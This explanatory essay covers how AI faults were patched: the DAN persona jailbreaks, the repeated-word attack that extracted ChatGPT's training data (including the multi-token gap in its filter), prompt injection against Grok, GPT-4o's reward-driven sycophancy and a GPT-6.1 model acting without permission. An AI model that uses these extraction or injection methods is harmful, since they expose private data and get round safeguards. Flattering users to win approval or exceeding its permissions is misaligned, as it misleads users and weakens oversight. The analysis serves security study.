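If users did write longer prompts because the old ones had stopped working, they would have learned from the update only that a prompt had failed, which anyone could find out by trying it. The update would not have shown them a new weakness, since the DAN prompts were public before OpenAI responded to them.

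The November safeguard did reveal what triggered it. A model that refuses to add 1 and 1 is clearly reacting to the text around the question, so an attacker who notices this knows which part to change. Shen and colleagues reasoned this way and were right. Ordinary users may have done the same, but Shen and colleagues do not trace any new prompt to such a discovery.

Members of Discord groups asked one another not to post prompts on public sites, where OpenAI might notice them. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The public could learn more from a fix for a prompt kept off public sites than from a fix for DAN.

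The three checks suggest that the November safeguard was a surface patch. First, the fault returned under new wording. Second, outsiders could not switch the safeguard off, but they could approximate doing so by rewording a prompt so that the safeguard missed it, and the underlying model often complied. Third, the fault also appeared in other companies' models. Prompts written for ChatGPT worked on Google's PaLM 2 and on the open-weight models ChatGLM and Vicuna, where the best of them succeeded at least 91% of the time.

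Persona jailbreaks probably work because developers want models to follow instructions and play characters when asked. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts for games and stories. A developer can keep training a filter on new jailbreaks, but a filter broad enough to catch every persona would also block people who only wanted to play a game.

### How repeating a word exposed training data

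On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated study when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt contained the same word several times. Three weeks later his team found that when asked to repeat one word over and over, ChatGPT would do so for a while and then drift into other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. The team calls this "divergence". Other people noticed the same behaviour in early August but did not realise where the text came from.

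Proving that it came from the training data was difficult because OpenAI does not publish that data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) use a strict definition. A passage x from the training data is extractable if somebody without access to that data can write a prompt p for which

Gen(p) = x,

where Gen(p) is the text the model generates in reply. A close paraphrase does not count.

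The researchers combined four large public collections of training text into a searchable nine-terabyte index as a substitute for OpenAI's data. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the index. They chose that threshold by comparing recent news articles with an older collection. Apart from quotations, they found no accidental match longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

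Older methods of extracting data had made ChatGPT look unusually private, because only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a memorised passage. The repeated-word attack raised that rate about 150-fold, and $200 worth of requests produced more than 10,000 different passages. The published version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the number at 27,171. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters, and others included poems, computer code and the contact details of real people. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

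The index missed many copied outputs. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found that 150 had been copied, while checking the same outputs against the index found only 70. They estimated that a richer attacker could extract about a gigabyte of text, but this figure is very rough because it assumes that ChatGPT would behave like a much smaller open model.

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and waited the usual 90 days before publishing on 28 November. By then, simply copying the attack into ChatGPT did not work. The news site 404 Media tried it and reported in *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* that ChatGPT refused.

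### The filter, and a gap in it

Users could see the fix. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*, from 4 December, reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as breaches of OpenAI's rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* quotes the warning, which said a request "may violate our content policy or terms of service", and notes that the terms did not explicitly forbid it. By then an attacker could learn nothing from the warning that was not already in the paper. In September or October it would have been a strong clue, because a company has no obvious reason to object to a repeated word. It is unclear exactly when OpenAI introduced the block, and nobody is known to have worked out the attack from it.

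The fix did not reach every copy of the model. For The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter tried the attack on GPT-3.5. The model only repeated the word when accessed through OpenAI's API, but it still drifted into random text through Microsoft's cloud service. The reporter could not confirm that any of this text came from the training data. Businesses using GPT-3.5 through Microsoft may therefore have remained vulnerable after the attack was public and OpenAI's direct customers were protected.

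Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, had been studying repetition since April 2023 and had already found that it could make the models ignore their instructions. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, report that when they tested OpenAI's filter in January 2024, it blocked prompts that repeated a single token many times but not prompts that repeated a sequence of more than one token. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word or a short phrase may be several.

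Some of those sequences still worked. GPT-3.5 produced more than 100 tokens that matched the public documentation of a piece of software. GPT-4, which the 2023 paper had not tested for this fault, produced a long passage that closely matched a particular edition of the Bible. These are only a few examples, and neither text is private, but OpenAI confirmed that both models had leaked training data.

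Nasr and colleagues had reported that only words consisting of one token made ChatGPT diverge, and that longer ones never did. OpenAI's filter matched that result, covering single-token words and leaving out longer ones. The two findings may not conflict, because the teams set up the repetition differently. Either way, OpenAI had built its filter around one demonstration, much as the software vendors in Stone's reviews of zero-days often blocked only the path they had been shown.

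Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January. Five days later its engineers saw that OpenAI's filter was blocking the longer sequences as well. OpenAI had asked for up to 90 days before publication, but agreed to let Dropbox publish on 19 March. Breitenbach and Wood do not report that anyone used the gap to steal data before OpenAI closed it.

It is harder to say how much the filter helped them find the gap. They knew about repetition before the filter existed, had read the paper, and came across one of the working sequences by chance. They could at least learn from the filter's refusals which repetitions OpenAI had already blocked. An attacker could have done the same, but only after having learned from the paper, or discovered independently, that repetition was worth trying.

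### Why the repeated word was not the cause

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post that accompanied the 2023 paper, distinguishes an exploit from the underlying flaw, or vulnerability, that it uses. The repeated-word prompt was the exploit. The researchers thought a developer could easily block it with a filter or by training the model to refuse, but called this "just a patch to the exploit, not a fix for the vulnerability".

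They identified two vulnerabilities: ChatGPT had memorised part of its training data, and certain prompts could make it diverge. Memorisation is the more basic vulnerability if the harm is a leak of private text, because no prompt can make a model recite a phone number it never stored, but a stored number may come out in response to a prompt that nobody has thought of yet. In the tea shop example, the memorised text corresponds to the discount code and the repeated word to the question in French.

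One experiment by Nasr and colleagues shows that ChatGPT had memorised text it rarely reproduced under ordinary prompting. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave ChatGPT the beginning of each and let it continue. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases. Given the same beginnings, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that had not been trained to hold conversations, completed 75% of them. The two models had evidently memorised the same material in their early training, but ChatGPT's later training as a chat assistant had mostly hidden it, so an ordinary privacy test would have missed most of it.

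Models can also diverge without leaking much training data. The 2025 version of the study tested 12 open models, and all of them diverged, some very often. But they hardly ever produced memorised text when they did. The largest Llama model tested did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and the researchers recovered text from 23 training documents. In 2023 the team thought that ChatGPT was the only commercial model vulnerable to the attack. This result therefore also changes the answer to the third check, because other models share both weaknesses, though ChatGPT leaked far more.

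The first two checks also point to a surface patch. Dropbox triggered the fault again with a different kind of repetition. The Decoder's test of Microsoft's service was close to a test without the patch. It suggests that GPT-3.5 still diverged where OpenAI's block was missing, although Microsoft could have been running a slightly different version.

### Repairing the divergence

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace this effect of repetition, at least in open models, to how models treat the first token of a text. As a model reads, it calculates how much attention to pay to each earlier token, and the first token gets an unusually large share. This seems to help the model write fluently. In the Llama and Mistral models that the researchers studied, the first layer marks the first token, and a few units in a later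 layer respond by greatly enlarging the numbers that represent it.

The marking fails on a long run of identical tokens. Yona and colleagues prove that as a token is repeated more times after a fixed opening, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of that token on its own. The model therefore represents the last of many copies almost as if it were the start of a new text.

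This happens because the shares of attention must add up to one, while the opening stays the same length. If the model paid equal attention to every token, an opening of 10 tokens followed by 500 copies would get 10/510 of the total, or about 2%. The user's request is in that opening, so it has less effect as the copies accumulate. Nasr's team had guessed at something similar in 2023. Training data consists of many documents joined with a marker between them, and the team suspected that repetition acted like that marker and led the model to begin a new document.

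Yona and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation by switching off the units responsible, which shrank the abnormally large numbers. They also showed that some sequences with no exact repetition have the same effect, so a filter for repeated tokens would miss them. They then made a small correction inside the model that dealt with both kinds of sequence without making the model worse at other tasks. This correction comes much closer than OpenAI's filter to repairing the root cause of divergence. The researchers could not test it on ChatGPT because they had no access to that model's internal workings.

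Even a perfect version of this repair would leave the memorised text in the model. In 2024 Nasr's team reached it another way, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The extra training undid ChatGPT's chat-assistant behaviour, and it went back to continuing whatever text it received, without needing a repeated word. This cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. With the most effective training examples, more than a fifth of each model's responses contained memorised text. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the beginnings of passages they had extracted earlier but left out of the new training, it completed over 75% of them exactly.

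The 2025 version describes the repeated-word attack as patched and divergence in general as unsolved. The researchers expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to block, because OpenAI would have to change a service it sells. To remove the cause, a developer would have to take the sensitive text out of the training data or stop the model from memorising it. Removing duplicate documents is a common precaution, but Nasr and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced how much training data they could extract from one family of open models.

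## Grok's published prompt edits, 2025

In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok, on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps earlier versions of every file. Anyone could then compare a new prompt with the previous one, much as attackers compare a program before and after a patch, but the prompt changes were in plain English. OpenAI had not published its fixes for persona prompts and repeated words, so outsiders had to work out what had changed from ChatGPT's refusals.

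Grok answers questions on its website and on X, Musk's social network, where users can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply.

### Why xAI published the prompts

Users could already get Grok to reveal its instructions. In February 2025, some asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and found that its prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had added the line thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. Fortune (2025) reported that he told critics he was glad xAI was keeping the prompts open. The line fixed an embarrassing answer only superficially, since the model could still find the sources it had been told to ignore.

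A more serious incident followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. xAI said the change was unauthorised. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim without evidence, when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI undid the change and promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company also promised to publish its prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

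Renée DiResta, who writes about online manipulation, had just drafted a call for public prompts with a version history when xAI promised to publish Grok's. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, she wrote that the promise might be a good thing or might be "transparency theater" that would soon end.

### The posts of 8 July

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By the following Monday the published prompt contained new instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. In a version from May, xAI had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream sources.

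When users complained that Grok had moved to the right, Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, pointed to these edits as an explanation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his explanation on the morning of Tuesday 8 July and does not mention antisemitism. That day Grok posted insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Czopek (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, collected the posts and the earlier incidents.

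xAI paused the bot's replies that evening and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, a non-profit, noticed the deletion and suggested that the line had caused the posts, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. Two days later Willison also named the published instructions as his best guess.

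On 12 July xAI gave a different explanation. It said that a change elsewhere in its code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had restored old instructions that it no longer meant to use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the change was live for 16 hours, which would mean until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI had run experiments to find out which instructions mattered, and blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Willison quotes xAI's account, which says these instructions led Grok to echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused to respond.

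The line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. Outsiders had correctly read the changes in the public file, but it did not contain all of Grok's instructions. Readers of ChatGPT's prompts had made a similar mistake that spring when they blamed its flattery on the deleted phrase about the user's "vibe".

Nobody outside xAI can fully check its explanation, because the old instructions were never public. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the prompt xAI published after the incident again allowed politically incorrect claims, now with "empirical evidence". Grok apparently did not repeat the posts of 8 July, which gives xAI's explanation some support. But the earlier published line allowing such claims and the old instructions were probably both active for most of that day, so they may have caused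 the posts together.

Willison also relayed an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change could push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If Bicking is right, the deeper fault was too little safety training, whichever line of the prompt triggered the behavior. Musk partly agreed. On 9 July he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", and three days later he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to find a prompt that avoided both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, and said that the next foundation model should be much better. On this view, deleting the old instructions removed the trigger, but the model might still respond just as badly to similar instructions.

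### The searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed another fault. When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. It did so when a user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Tests by the news agency AFP, reported by SpaceDaily, found that Grok consulted Musk's views on certain questions but not on most. Small changes in wording mattered. Asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer from a range of sources, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

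This time the published prompt did not help explain the fault, because it contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison suggested that Grok identified xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and inferred that it should look up Musk's position. xAI later gave much the same explanation.

By 13 July xAI had added a comment to the published prompt, in which a developer wrote that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI therefore regarded the searches as a fault in the model, and would have to rely on a few sentences of instructions to suppress them until it had retrained or replaced the model. A business running Grok 4 with a different prompt might still get answers based on Musk's posts, though the comment did not confirm this.

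On 15 July xAI announced a new prompt line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second edit told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for questions about it. Grok has no surname, and when users asked for one, it had searched the web, found posts about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". Willison recorded that xAI later added "even when asked" to this second instruction in the published file, which suggests that the first version had failed when a user asked for a search.

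### Forty-one questions for each prompt

Outsiders could also use the old prompts to measure the edits' effects. The New York Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and asked Grok to answer them under the different system prompts that xAI had used. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters used the API, where they could supply the old prompts themselves. If the underlying model stays the same, differences between the answers should come from the prompts, apart from some random variation.

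By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). These figures do not measure how far each answer moved.

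Some edits changed Grok's answers substantially. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In another case, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. WUSF (2025) reported that Musk said he would "fix that by morning" and that the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

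xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts shifted Grok's answers well to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. Reports conflict about what happened next. The Decoder writes that on 15 July xAI restored a prompt permitting politically incorrect answers, while Business Ghana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* describes a mid-July edit that removed this permission. xAI keeps separate prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, so the two reports may describe different files.

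The Times also tested a version without these instructions that xAI sells to businesses. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant. Musk, however, saw the edits as a repair for Grok's supposedly "woke" answers. By that standard, they worked on government and the economy but backfired on many social questions. One possible reason is that an instruction to be politically incorrect or to distrust the media does not specify an opinion on abortion, so the model has to draw one from its training, which the prompt does not change.

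The test could not fully recreate the bot of 8 July, because some of its instructions were missing from the published prompts.

### What an attacker could learn

Publishing the prompts helped people who wanted to hold xAI to account. Hansen could explain the shift to the right within about a day or two of the edit, and the Times could test old prompts months later. The published prompts also helped researchers. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological steering from outside, mostly used short prompts written for the purpose. It then took Grok 4's real prompt, made a second version biased towards a conservative Christian worldview, and found that its method seemed to work on these longer prompts too.

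The same edits gave attackers a list of situations that xAI knew Grok handled badly. Most of the entries were already public.

| Edit in July 2025 | Weakness it pointed to | Public before the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI | Grok looked up its owner's opinions | Yes, users had demonstrated it |
| Do not trust outside sources about Grok's identity | Grok repeated what strangers posted about it | Partly; xAI explained the cause when it announced the edit |
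| Avoid such searches "even when asked" | The first version of the instruction had a gap | Probably only to users who had tried it |
| Ignore demands for a partisan answer or a fixed format | Forced choices made Grok take sides | Yes, users had shown one-word answers |

The identity edit was potentially the most useful to an attacker because it addressed only one example of a wider problem. Grok reads strangers' posts on X, which exposes it to prompt injection. Attackers could already have learned this in February 2025, three months before xAI published any prompts, when Fabian Stelzer showed that instructions planted in a post could control Grok 3's answers to other people's questions.

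An earlier demonstration did depend on the contents of the prompt. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected instructions could single out particular people, because Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. He had reported his findings to xAI, which closed them as "Informational". His work shows that knowing a prompt can make an attack more precise, though he learned what Grok's prompt contained before the GitHub files existed.

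Neither the press coverage of these incidents nor Willison's running log of them documents an attack that used the published edits. This is weak evidence that publishing the edits was safe, since attackers have no reason to explain where they got an idea. The recorded harm came from xAI's own changes to the prompt, and from users who provoked the bot after those changes had made it easier to provoke.

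The bigger weakness of xAI's publishing scheme in 2025 was that it was incomplete. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, urged the company to publish every new prompt there automatically. Automatic publishing would have exposed the old instructions while they were still active, provided it also included text added by other parts of the code.

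### Publication into 2026

In November 2025 xAI was still publishing the system prompts of its leading models. Of the eight companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic did the same, and it had published the prompts for Claude's website and apps since August 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none, although outsiders sometimes find revealing lines in such prompts anyway, such as one about goblins in OpenAI's.

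The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI also promised after the May incident to keep the published prompts up to date. xAI's safety framework of December 2025 lists system prompts among its safeguards, alongside training and filters, but does not include them in the information xAI may publish (xAI, 2025). By late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks the GitHub files, showed that they had last changed six months earlier. xAI had released Grok 4.20 in the meantime. In July 2026 the company published the code of its programming assistant, Grok Build, including the system prompt. It released the code as a single version, so Willison could read the current prompt but not see how it had changed.

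An edit to the prompt may now have more effect than it did in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model follows system prompts more closely, which made it more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse. Under such prompts, it cooperated with misuse in 32% of xAI's tests, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. A well-written fix should therefore work better on the newer model, but an unauthorised edit like the one in May 2025 could also do more damage.

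Prompts explain only some of the changes in Grok's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8% of its answers to the first question, while Grok 4.3 took one for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The study could not determine whether xAI intended the change or caused it accidentally through other training decisions. No one can now repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available to query, and its published prompts are of little use for such a test without the model.

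## Flattery and goblins: two OpenAI faults traced to training, 2025–2026

A system prompt determines only part of how a chatbot behaves, and most of the rest comes from training that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI has twice published an account of a fault that began in training. The first was GPT-4o's flattery of users in April 2025, and the second was the mentions of goblins that began appearing in OpenAI models' answers that November.

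### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 without an announcement, expecting users to notice little. By Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman was calling the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promising fixes, some that day, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

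Sycophancy is the usual term for this fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model learns what makes its answers look better to the people judging them without improving the answers. The updated model gave people empty praise. More seriously, OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice.

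On Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt to tell the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It began the rollback on Monday 28 April. The edit revealed almost nothing new, since users had been posting examples of the flattery all weekend.

The prompt edit misled people about the cause of the flattery, partly because of OpenAI. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Readers who blamed the deleted "vibe" phrase were therefore following a lead from inside the company. Other observers pointed out that the phrase had been in the system message long before the flattery began.

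### A reward for being liked

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback and gave few details. One commentary, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it "paper thin". A longer account followed on 2 May. Willison (2025), who had also found the first one thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

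The longer account describes how the company updates a model. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

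The balance between the signals matters as much as the signals themselves. As a simplified picture, suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of two scores:

R = w₁ × (main score) + w₂ × (user approval).

A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, even though neither answer has changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

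Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

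The thumbs signal was one of several changes. Others involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users, which OpenAI had seen make the flattery worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away, so the signal is a likely but unproven cause.

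### Why the tests missed it

The update passed OpenAI's standard tests of knowledge, skill and behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems and had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But these comparisons rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had used as a reward. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups by flattering people would probably do well on such a test.

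The best warning came from the expert testers who talk to each model before its release, some of whom reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone. OpenAI chose its numbers over their impressions and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. A later decision fits that promise. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of how well it adhered to what people wanted, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.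 These faults showed up in tests, though, and a model that takes unauthorised actions is easier to reject than one that users enjoy. It would be harder to hold back another version that scored well and pleased users but made a few testers uneasy.

### What the rollback left in place

Unlike the prompt edit, the rollback removed the model that the new rewards had shaped, but the restored version may still have had the fault. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and OpenAI withdrew only the latest. The company described the restored version as "more balanced". The commentary that found the first explanation thin also cites Rolling Stone's reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made an existing problem much worse.

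OpenAI planned to keep learning from users' approval, but to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction, a form of approval that is harder to win with a compliment. It also planned to change its training methods and system prompts, and to expand user testing before each release. Because no single default personality could suit everybody, it planned to let people choose from several. The goblins came from training a model to play one of these personalities.

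### Tracing the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI recalls that the increases did not seem especially alarming, and that a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

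Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they were appearing. At the time, users could select a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it. If the model had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

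The prompt could account for some of the whimsy, but the passages that OpenAI published from it do not mention any creatures. Investigators therefore turned to the training. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they took answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. For each reward signal and each dataset, the comparison amounts to

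uplift = average reward with a creature − average reward without one.

The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets. If goblins had no effect on the signal, the expected share would have been closer to half.

The percentage does not show how large the preference was. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward could have favoured their general style rather than the goblins themselves. Either way, the model would have learned to mention goblins, because answers that did so tended to score well.

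This explained the goblins in Nerdy's answers, but a third of all mentions came from elsewhere. OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. In a hypothetical case, if mentions tripled from 1 to 3 in every hundred answers with the prompt, they might also triple from 1 to 3 in every ten thousand without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training, even though the reward applied only there.

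OpenAI could then have made the problem worse by training on the model's own answers, as developers often do with text from an earlier version. Once the Nerdy reward had made goblins more common, some appeared in these training examples, and the model trained on them became more likely to mention goblins even before it was rewarded again. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

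This investigation was much easier than the one into GPT-4o because "goblin" is an unusual word. OpenAI could count its uses in billions of words of text and see which personality had produced them. Flattery can't be counted this way because it has no such marker, and even a phrase like "great question" is sometimes deserved praise.

### Why the habit spread beyond one personality

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, took up this problem with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained copies of each to mention goblins, to be sycophantic, to reason more briefly or to cheat on programming tests. Each copy learned one habit under one of 15 system prompts, which made 120 trained models in all. The researchers then tried the models under other prompts and measured how far the habit had spread:

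narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

A high number means the habit stayed where the model learned it. If the model learned the habit at all, a number near zero means it appeared almost equally everywhere.

The researchers explain this by proposing that a model has a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant it plays without a system prompt, and that this persona influences how it plays every other character. Training under a prompt that leaves the model close to its default would then change something all the characters share, while training under a more unusual prompt would mostly change that prompt's character. To test this, they compared the models' internal activity under each prompt with their activity under the default, before training. The further a prompt moved this activity from the default, the narrower the habits trained under it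 tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

On this account, though, mentions of goblins should have been mostly confined to the nerdy mentor persona. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a model to mention goblins under a "playful mentor" prompt. The goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. In OpenAI's case, however, the mentions spread beyond the persona.

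A second experiment suggests a reason. The researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then under other prompts. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. The earlier training, under the default persona, had made the later training spread almost everywhere. OpenAI may have done something similar by accident when it reused answers containing goblins as general training examples. This is a guess, since OpenAI's models are far larger and OpenAI rewarded the goblins through reinforcement learning, while these experiments taught them by example.

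Zhao and colleagues also found a way to keep a habit in its place. Ordinary training only asks the model to do well on the new task. They added a penalty for changing how it answers under its default prompt:

total loss = task loss + D(original default answers, new default answers),

where D measures how much the probabilities of the model's words have changed (technically, a Kullback–Leibler divergence). The table shows what happened to goblins taught under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default and so spreads habits easily.

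| Model | Training | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| | With the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| | With the penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

A developer might use this penalty to keep a playful persona's quirks away from people who aren't using that persona. The persona would still talk about goblins as long as the reward encouraged it.

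### The line in the Codex prompt

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins then became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking, as expected, since that setting had produced two thirds of them, but the model itself had not changed. To address the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures from future training and filtered out examples containing the creature words.

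GPT-5.5 started training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. A rollback would have been a poor option here because the habit had built up over several generations of models.

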